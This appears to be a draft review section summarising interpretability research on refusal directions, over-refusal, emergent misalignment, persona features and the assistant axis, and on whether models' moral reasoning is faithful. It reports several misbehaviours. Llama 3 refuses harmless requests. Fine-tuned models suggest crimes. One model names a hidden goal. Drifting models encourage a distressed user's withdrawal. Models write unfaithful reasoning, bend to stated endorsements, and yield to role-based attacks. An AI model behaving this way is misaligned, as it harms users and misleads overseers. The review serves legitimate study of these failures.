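*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models. But *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025) describes refusal in six models as nonlinear and multidimensional, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each produce refusal.

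In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harm has its own direction, separate from the refusal direction, which researchers had often treated as the model's representation of harm. They studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared activations at two tokens. The first was the last token of the user's request, and the second was the last of the standard markers that follow every request and begin the assistant's turn.

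The useful cases were a model's mistakes, when it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues used differences in means to build a harm direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. Pushing a model along either direction could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100 percent of the time. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. This would make sense if harm is one input to the decision to refuse and the refusal direction is closer to that decision.

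Both pushes can end in a refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which the pushes would have opposite effects. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, where the right answer is "No", a push along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model represented the request as harmful, while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had represented harm, both pushes should have produced "Certainly".

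This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but there is some doubt about what the second one represents. In this task "No" is an answer to a question, so the "refusal" direction may partly represent negative replies. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that larger models work the same way.

They also found that the harm direction varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, while the equivalent average for its refusal direction was 0.89. This fits the findings on Claude, in which many specific dangers lead to a more general refusal.

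### What post-training adds

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. For each attention and MLP layer, they trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what that layer adds to the residual stream. They also measured how much each addition favours refusal. To do this, they converted the stream before and after the addition into word probabilities, as the model does at its last layer, and computed

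refusal evidence = log(probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words)

An MLP that raises the odds of refusal from 1:1 to 10:1 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds. The researchers subtracted the average addition on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so an MLP that favoured refusal equally on every prompt would score zero.

Harm was already readable in the base models, most clearly from early attention layers, and post-training did not systematically make it more readable. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the network supplied 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contributions in the median base model and 64 percent after post-training. These results support the proposal of Lindsey and colleagues better than their own dictionaries do. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) similarly finds a representation of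 harm, shared across languages, in the middle layers of a multilingual model, and a nearly unrelated change in the late layers when the model refuses.

Weng and colleagues then studied six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harm was readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the answer began, when the median score jumped to 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the score at the same point was 13.9. The reasoning may still have contributed to the decision, because the score tracks whether the next word is likely to be a refusal word. Such a word is rarely likely halfway through an analysis, even if the model was already going to refuse.

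Recognising harm also takes less moral information than judging an act right or wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, built a set of moral directions from three collections of moral texts and patched them between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3, an open model from Ai2. Patching more of these directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions.

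In OLMo-3, then, a refusal to help with the will could depend on a general signal of harm and hardly at all on the relative's trust or the user's duty to her. Other models may differ. In a less thorough comparison, refusal in Llama drew on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the direction for refusing with the direction for disapproving at the token where the reply begins. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But activations at that token vary along so few dimensions that 95 percent of pairs of unrelated directions would have a cosine up to 0.41. The 0.10 therefore shows only that no relation was detectable.

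### Harmless requests that models refuse

Wrongful refusals help show what triggers the refusal mechanism. When asked "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", Llama 3 replied that it couldn't provide information on how to do that, then suggested speaking to a career counsellor. That advice suits someone leaving a job, so the model had evidently represented what the user meant and refused anyway. It also refused to explain how to "strangle options", a question about financial trading.

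Zhao and colleagues scored such requests by comparing the activation h at the end of the request with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

A negative score means that the request is closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. All of the wrongly refused requests scored negative in Llama 2, as did 92 percent in Qwen2 and 78.5 percent in Llama 3. The harmless examples included other questions from the same test set, so some of this closeness may come from similar style. Still, the models seem to have correctly represented most of these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

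Weng and colleagues report that wrongly refused requests have higher harm-recognition scores than harmless requests the model answers. This is compatible with the previous finding, although it looks like the opposite. A question about strangling options could be closer to the harmful examples than a question about soup is, but still closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. Some wrongful refusals may therefore start with a slightly raised harm signal that is enough to trigger refusal in the later layers.

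One explanation for why wording has this effect is that models can learn to associate refusal with the harmless words that also appear in harmful training requests. If many of these requests began with "Develop a strategy for", that phrase alone could make an apology more likely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this by removing the explicitly harmful words from training examples and keeping the rest. The remaining text produced activations closer to those of harmless requests that models refused than to those of harmless requests that they answered.

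Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that wrongful refusals are also more varied inside the model. One direction captures refusals of harmful requests whatever the task, whereas the directions for wrongful refusals differ from task to task. One would expect this if refusals of harmful requests had a common cause and wrongful refusals had many local ones.

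Claude's refusal of the bleach advertisement depended on the danger of the mixture, a morally relevant fact. If the word "sever" caused Llama 3's refusal, that refusal was a vocabulary trap in Dasdan and colleagues' sense. A model can therefore meet the standard for moral competence on one request and fail it on another. The user can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart, because both can use the same words.

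### Rules, creeds and commitments

If the words of a refusal are a poor guide to its cause, a refusal that professes deep conviction may be no better. A developer might nevertheless hope that a model trained to treat its principles as part of who it is would keep to them more reliably. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, tested this with three small chat models and four sets of 130 training examples. Another model wrote the replies in these sets, guided by closely matching safety principles in different styles:

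- Plain rules, such as not assisting illegal activities.
- A creed, with the rules as the commandments of Saint Lumina, who belongs to an invented faith called the Borrowed Spark.
- The same creed, with 20 of the 30 ordinary questions and answers replaced by examples in which the assistant confesses its worldview.
- Professional commitments, such as "I will not deceive users", without any religious language or claims about what the assistant is.

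In one training prompt, a user with heart problems asks how many energy drinks to have in a day. The creed version answers that suggesting a number would "return flame to darkness". The professional version says that energy drinks are dangerous for someone with heart problems and recommends seeing a doctor.

Zhang then gave each model 320 requests that it should refuse. Two language models judged the replies, and a person reviewed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure. The table shows the percentage refused.

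| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Rules | 64.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
| Creed with confession | 63.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| Professional commitments | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

The professional commitments worked best in all three models. The creed did better than plain rules in Llama and Gemma, but adding the confession significantly reduced refusals in both. In Qwen, the differences between the rules and the two creeds were small enough to be due to chance. Professing a faith was therefore unnecessary for the largest gains, and professing it at greater length did not help. (Whether safety training changes what models say about real religions is a separate question.)

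These results are clearer evidence against religious conviction as the source of safe conduct than against conviction in general, because the professional version also contains many first-person commitments. In its instructions, protecting people is "a core responsibility of my role", and one of its training replies includes the claim that its principles "aren't a persona I can shed". It is more direct than the creed, so the improvement could come from the tone, the commitments or dropping the religion. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate a single factor and that larger models might make better use of a creed.

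A higher refusal rate also does not necessarily mean safer conduct. Of the 47 additional requests that Qwen refused after training on the professional version, 34 concerned copyright. Zhang argues that steady scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning rule out excessive refusal, but these tests are multiple-choice, and a model has little reason to refuse such questions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would have been a better test of excessive refusal.

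Zhang did not examine the models' activations. Given what Weng and colleagues found about post-training, a likely explanation is that all four sets of examples left the models' recognition of harm much as it was and changed how readily that recognition led to a refusal. Direct replies might make that change more effectively than sermons. Measuring harm recognition and refusal evidence in the twelve trained models would test this explanation.

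## Which character speaks, and how emotions shape its choices

Zhang's four training sets taught much the same principles in different voices, so the models may have learned what sort of speaker to portray as well as when to refuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases a general account of chat assistants on this idea. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, because knowing something about the writer makes text easier to predict. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

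If this is right, a model uses cues in its training data or prompt to form an internal representation of the kind of speaker producing the text, and that representation shapes its moral tone and many kinds of answers at once, including answers on subjects unrelated to the cues. The same model could represent the facts of the deathbed lie identically when portraying a hospice nurse and when portraying a swindler, yet give opposite verdicts.

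### From cues to a character

A few words can be enough to cue a model to speak as a different character. When Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal. But paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so making them is an obvious goal for a model to name when it continues the thoughts of a scheming AI.

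Training examples can work as cues too. One version of the hypothesis, which Marks and colleagues discuss, treats each example as evidence about the speaker. With two possible speakers, one malicious and one helpful, the update would be

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose the odds that the speaker is a malicious programmer rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 99. A malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of all answers, and a helpful one does so by accident in 1 percent. One insecure answer multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of a malicious speaker from 1 to about 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it and the odds would not have changed.

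Real models behave somewhat like this. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but Marks and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the code stays the same and the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. If the model had merely absorbed bad habits from the code, changing the requests should not have mattered. Still, they think the strict version of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning only updates a prediction about the speaker, is somewhat too strong. Post-trained models also have a few features that their base models lack, some of them related to refusal.

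### How bad car advice produces a criminal

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They generated good and bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelance work, while a copy trained on bad car advice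 suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Copies trained on good advice did not change in this way. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, perhaps because absurd advice can pass for a joke. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so bad advice must do more than weaken trained refusals.

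The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on bad advice written by people produced broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning also harmed answers to some questions more than others, and that they could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A model's existing associations with a question seem to affect how far the new character shows in its reply.

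Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. According to Marks and colleagues, it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

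The researchers chose these ten features because they could cause misalignment, so steering against them is a more informative test. Doing so suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which suggests that those models' bad behaviour depended on the features. The researchers also limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

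*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters that people use to bypass safety training, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

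These results support all three steps but leave some doubt about the second. A feature for sarcasm or manipulation represents a trait, and several traits becoming stronger together might look like a new character even if the model doesn't represent any one person.

### Directions for single traits

Chen and colleagues (2025) studied traits one at a time, using what they called persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts with only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure uses the description to obtain activations with and without the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the means of these two sets of activations, similar to the vectors Yu and colleagues used for moral foundations.

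The traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering a model along a trait's vector produced the corresponding behaviour, and steering against it reduced that behaviour. Developers can also project a model's activations onto the vectors to detect a change of character after fine-tuning. As Marks and colleagues point out, prompts, examples within a conversation and training data all move a model along the same vectors. A prompt telling a model to be cruel and training data that makes it cruel therefore seem to act partly through the same internal state.

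Chen and colleagues broke the "evil" vector down into sparse features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The name may therefore be too broad. A direction built from insults and conspiracy theories describes a recognisable kind of nasty speaker, but a courteous official who approves an atrocity might score low on it.

### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps where the Assistant sits among other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from professionals such as accountants to ghosts and hive minds, and answered the same 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. Another model discarded answers that did not fit the role. Each role's position on the map is the average activation over its remaining answers.

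The researchers then looked for the directions along which these positions differ most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other, and the default Assistant was very close to the professional extreme. They defined the assistant axis as

v = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean activation of all fully played roles

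Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose, and Qwen, playing a software debugger, wrote that it prayed to "the god of the code".

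These models appear to produce the mystical style when they are steered far from the Assistant but not toward any particular role. The far end of the axis is an average over many roles, including prophets, hermits and bards, and the style appeared only under strong steering. It therefore does not show that the Assistant has a hidden faith.

The axis partly predates the post-training that produces the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axes from post-trained Gemma and Llama models and used them to steer the corresponding base models, which they prompted with openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models wrote as therapists and consultants more often, and as speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose significantly less often. Pretraining had apparently already separated helpful professionals from spiritual figures, and post-training placed the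 Assistant near the professionals.

Distance from the Assistant also predicts harmful answers, though only moderately. The researchers put Qwen into a role, then asked it a harmless question and a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demons were much more likely to help with something harmful. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, not whether the new character is good or bad.

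To hold models in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (0.5, 0.4) becomes (2, 0.4), while (2.5, 0.4) stays as it is. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using those same attacks and tests, so the benefit on new ones may be smaller.

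### Emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues also tracked models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. Models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or editing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed distress or demanded that the model describe its own experience had this effect.

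This drift changed what the models encouraged people to do. In one conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from everyone else. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and missed what may have been a reference to suicide. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with activation capping, both models' replies were still sympathetic but suggested contact with other people, so the harmful encouragement could be removed without losing the warmth. These are a few selected conversations with simulated users, so they cannot show how often such failures occur.

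Assistants also express emotions of their own. Marks and colleagues cite Claude models expressing distress at repeated requests for harmful content, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressing panic while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language. They explain it by proposing that the model represents the Assistant as humanlike and predicts what a person in its position would express.

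Gemini's panic coincided with worse reasoning and decisions. If the model was portraying a panicking player, it may have portrayed that player's bad decisions too, and the emotion would then be part of the cause. But a difficult stretch of the game could have caused both the panic and the mistakes. Steering a model along a direction for panic while keeping the game position fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

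Neither explanation requires the model to feel anything. Marks and colleagues write that even if developers did not try to shape emotional language during post-training, the model's emotional language would probably just mimic the pretraining text. They regard conscious experience in AI systems as plausible but highly uncertain. Training an assistant to deny having emotions would not show whether it has them, and they suspect it could backfire, because the model might come to represent the Assistant as someone who has emotions and lies about them. They predict this from their hypothesis and do not report an experiment that tests it.

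### Whose values they are

If training on bad car advice can corrupt an assistant and 200 examples can repair it, the assistant does not seem to hold its values very firmly. One reading, similar to the role-play view, is that the values belong only to a character, and the model would portray a swindler just as easily. Another is that having values could amount to no more, for a language model, than having a character that training has made stable and that governs what the system does. Both readings allow that the Assistant is a character. They differ on whether its values could belong to anything beyond that character, and the difference is observable only in whether the values persist when the context changes.

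Several findings favour the first reading. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. The text of a user's latest message alone predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. They infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. That inference is slightly hasty, because a message from the middle of a therapy conversation also carries information about what came before it. Placing identical messages after different conversations would be a better test.

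Models also drop the Assistant character when the format changes, whereas a person's values normally stay the same. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a chat, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a fragment of a programming file and continued the file.

Some evidence also supports the second reading. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user instructed Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, then asked ordinary practical questions. Qwen gradually returned to the Assistant's usual range and, when asked about obtaining a fake passport, refused in half of the runs. The default character seems to be one the model tends to return to, at least when its tasks resemble an assistant's.

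There is evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads, and a request for a program to poison a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, which also swapped the sides of the coin, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model was typically close to even.

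Here the model was writing the user's words, so one of the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not speaking. This is some evidence that a value can persist when the speaker changes. But the unwelcome task in the published example is also dangerous, and training may simply have made the model avoid words that lead towards dangerous text. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one preferred and one disliked, would show whether the effect extends to preferences in general.

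Even a reliable effect would be compatible with several accounts of how the model relates to the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of them. At one extreme, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, the model resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals, and the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters it runs. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how fully it explains their behavior.

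An intermediate possibility makes it harder to judge a model by its character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would sincerely say he doesn't know, so the system as a whole would deceive its users even though every character in it was honest. A probe for dishonesty in the character might find nothing.

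The first reading fits the open models that Lu and colleagues studied better, since the models' behavior changes a lot with the role and the conversation. The coin experiment gives the second reading some support in a more capable model. Neither result shows that the same internal state produces a given value in different characters. To look for such a state, researchers could have a model play a nurse, a Jesuit and a swindler, and find what in the activations makes each character disapprove of the deathbed lie. They could then test whether removing what they found for one character has the same effect in the others.

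---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.

I left out Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to the researcher's note, the tool marked this paper "not to be used", with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. It is still unclear whether that covers the supplied copy. The section therefore omits the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the blackmail and cheating results, and the paper's limits on claims about feeling. I also left out the Luo Lab page, which comments on the same paper. If you confirm that the paper may be used, this material belongs under "Emotional conversations".

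## Whether the stated moral reasons produce the verdict

An assistant that judges the deathbed lie will usually explain its verdict, whichever character it is playing. It might write that the relative asked for the truth, that lying would betray her trust, and that the lie is therefore wrong. The text alone cannot show whether those reasons produced the verdict, because a model trained on human arguments could write the same sentences either way.

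### Three ways to relate reasons and a verdict

The written reasons may cause the verdict. Each token a model generates depends on the text before it, so a sentence about trust can make "wrong" more likely a few lines later. The reasons may instead rationalise the verdict, if the model internally reaches "wrong" first and then produces considerations that fit. Or the two may have a common cause, such as a representation of the relative's request that leads the model both to mention trust and to answer "wrong", without the mention affecting the answer.

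Reasons written after the verdict cannot have caused it. If the reasons come first, all three relations are possible, because a model can represent what it is going to write well before writing it, as Claude did with rhymes.

To find out whether the reasons cause the verdict, researchers keep the question the same and change the reasoning. They can edit a sentence, cut the reasoning short and force an answer, or replace the whole text. The effect is

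effect = P(verdict | question, original reasoning) − P(verdict | question, altered reasoning)

Suppose an assistant answers "wrong" in 80 of 100 runs after its own reasoning about trust, but in only 30 of 100 after replacement reasoning about sparing pain. The effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If it answered "wrong" 80 times in both cases, the result would suggest rationalisation or a common cause. Researchers could then try to tell these apart by steering the model's internal verdict towards "acceptable" before it writes anything. The reasons should change to match under rationalisation, but stay the same if they depend directly on the relative's request.

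*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends such tests for judging whether a reasoning trace, the text a model writes on the way to an answer, is faithful. If changing the trace rarely changes the answer, the trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation. It may still be of some use, though, because the question contains all the facts. If the sentence about the relative's request is removed from the trace, the model can get the same point from the question, much as a backup head takes over when researchers disable the usual one.

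### Replacing a model's reasoning

The most direct experiment on moral reasoning is in an appendix to *MoReBench* (2025), a test that scores models' reasoning against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each action. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and recorded the choice again.

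| Model | Choices changed by an opposing argument | Choices changed by an agreeing argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

(The description of the method lists a Qwen model instead of GPT-5-mini, so the middle row may belong to Qwen.)

The agreeing arguments are a good control. They show that replacing a model's reasoning with text written by someone else has little effect unless the text supports the other action. An argument placed where a model normally reasons is therefore usually enough to determine its choice.

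*MoReBench* concludes that reasoning is probably faithful in this setting, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The results show how a model responds to an argument it receives, but not where its own arguments come from. If an early leaning determined which considerations the model wrote down, its reasoning would nearly always agree with that leaning, and an opposing argument could still overturn the choice. The models may also have copied the expert's conclusion without using the considerations that led to it. Researchers could test this by deleting the conclusion or attaching the opposite one to the same considerations.

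### Causes missing from the reasons

A model's stated reasons can cause its verdict and still mislead the reader about where the verdict came from. Suppose a user hints that they disapprove of the deathbed lie, and the assistant writes three paragraphs about honesty before calling the lie wrong. Replacing those paragraphs might well change the verdict, but if the hint determined which paragraphs the assistant wrote, the explanation omits the most important cause.

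Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what led to a model's answer. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that even models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may differ.

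Moral verdicts also depend on morally irrelevant details. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on a sample of 1,200 cases, varying the prompt format, such as where the instructions appeared and the order of the possible answers. The verdicts still depended substantially on the format, which should have mattered less if reasoning helped the models work through the facts. Under superficial rewording, QwQ-32B changed 26.9 percent of its verdicts, compared with 12.9 to 21.2 percent for other models. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed by chance even if the models had answered an identically worded question twice.

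The verdicts agreed across all three formats in 37.9 percent of cases when the reasoning included a verification step under every format, compared with 76.2 percent when it never included one. Models may check their work more often on difficult cases, so the checking may not have caused the disagreement.

Reasoning can even strengthen an influence that a good reasoner would resist. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving an argument for it. The models followed these endorsements more often when asked to reason first, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong according to the benchmark.

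Kim and Flanigan's main conclusion is less secure. When models were not asked to reason, they adopted the right moral answer under pressure 36.8 percent of the time and the wrong one 37.1 percent of the time. Kim and Flanigan interpret this as evidence that the models respond to pressure regardless of its direction. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on 50.3 percent of these two-option questions, about what chance would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the two rates should be about equal however well the model handles pressure. The effect of asking for reasoning does not depend on the labels, because compliance rose in both directions.

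### Reasons given before and after a choice

If models sometimes justify a choice after making it, the order in which they choose and explain should affect the reasons they give. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested this on 640 trolley problems involving a self-driving car. They asked models either to reason step by step and then choose whom to save, or to choose and then explain. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were outcome-based, such as saving the most lives or the people with most to contribute, and half were duty-based, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then computed

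gap = share of outcome-based reasons − share of duty-based reasons

Outcome-based reasons made up about 53 percent of the reasons given before the choice and 62 percent of those given after it, which correspond to average gaps of 0.052 and 0.230 between outcome-based and duty-based reasons. Reasoning before the choice was therefore nearly even on average, with a slight lean towards outcomes, although the abstract describes it as favouring duties. Duty-based reasons were in the majority only for dilemmas about gender and social status.

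Reasoning before choosing also changed the choices. For dilemmas with groups of different sizes, Samway and colleagues scored models from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). Models averaged 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they chose first. When they chose first, they appealed to outcomes more but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that models choosing first rely on learned associations with different kinds of people and construct an outcome-based justification afterwards. For example, a model might save one doctor rather than five criminals and then cite the doctor's future contribution to society.

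This is reasonable evidence that reasoning before answering influences the verdict, though the researchers say they cannot establish causality. Reasoning first also gives the model more computation, which could change its choice regardless of what the reasoning contains. Because the choices differed, the reasons may also differ partly because they support different choices. Comparing only cases where a model made the same choice both times would remove this problem.

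Five of six models trained to reason gave more outcome-based reasons than the similar ordinary models they were paired with, and all six saved the larger group more often. The pattern therefore does not mean that more deliberation leads to more duty-based reasons. Duty-based reasons also do not necessarily favour the smaller group. Treating everyone equally counts as a duty-based reason, and models that often cited it also tended to save more people.

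### Elevated reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat and colleagues used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral justification to look for a mismatch between reasons and choices. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to other people's expectations and to rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as universal rights at Stages 5 and 6. About half of human responses are at Stage 4.

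Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They used three kinds of prompt and collected more than 600 responses. A language model sorted these by stage of moral development and placed 86 percent at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20 percent for people. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

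The stage scores are weak evidence for that claim. Post-training rewards answers that mention rights and dignity, and the highest stages are partly defined by such language, so a model may score high only because it has learned to use those words. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity. However, a model could learn the vocabulary from training and still apply the principles when making a choice.

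A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices, which the researchers call moral decoupling, would be better evidence about whether the stated reasons produce the verdict. In some models, Stage 5 and 6 justifications accompanied choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Most models' reasons and choices were broadly aligned, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

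However, choices probably don't have stages. Kohlberg's theory classifies justifications, and at most of its stages a person can defend either side of a dilemma. The paper's charts divide actions into breaking and following a rule, and present principled rule-breaking as the expected result of high-stage reasoning. A model that recommended telling a patient the truth, on the grounds that this respects her dignity, would then presumably count as inconsistent, even though its reason supports its choice.

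Kasat and colleagues also report that the models' reasoning varied unusually little across dilemmas. Average stages ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The intraclass correlation, which measures consistency across dilemmas, exceeded 0.90 for every model, whereas it is typically below 0.60 for people. The researchers conclude that models give essentially the same response whatever the problem.

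Two of their own figures contradict this. The caption of one describes DeepSeek V3.1's consistency as notably low. The other shows that the choices depended strongly on the dilemma. Models almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and almost always followed it in the doctor case. Since the style of the reasons is uniform, it cannot explain why the choices vary, but the particular facts and principles in each response might. Kasat and colleagues did not alter any of the reasons to see whether the choices would change.

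### Switching between ethical theories

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps each. Another language model scored the content of each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people.

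The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time, depending on the model. One theory led at all four steps in 16.4 to 17.8 percent of complete answers. If each step's leading theory were drawn at random from three equally common ones, it would change 67 percent of the time, and one theory would lead at all four steps in about 4 percent of answers.

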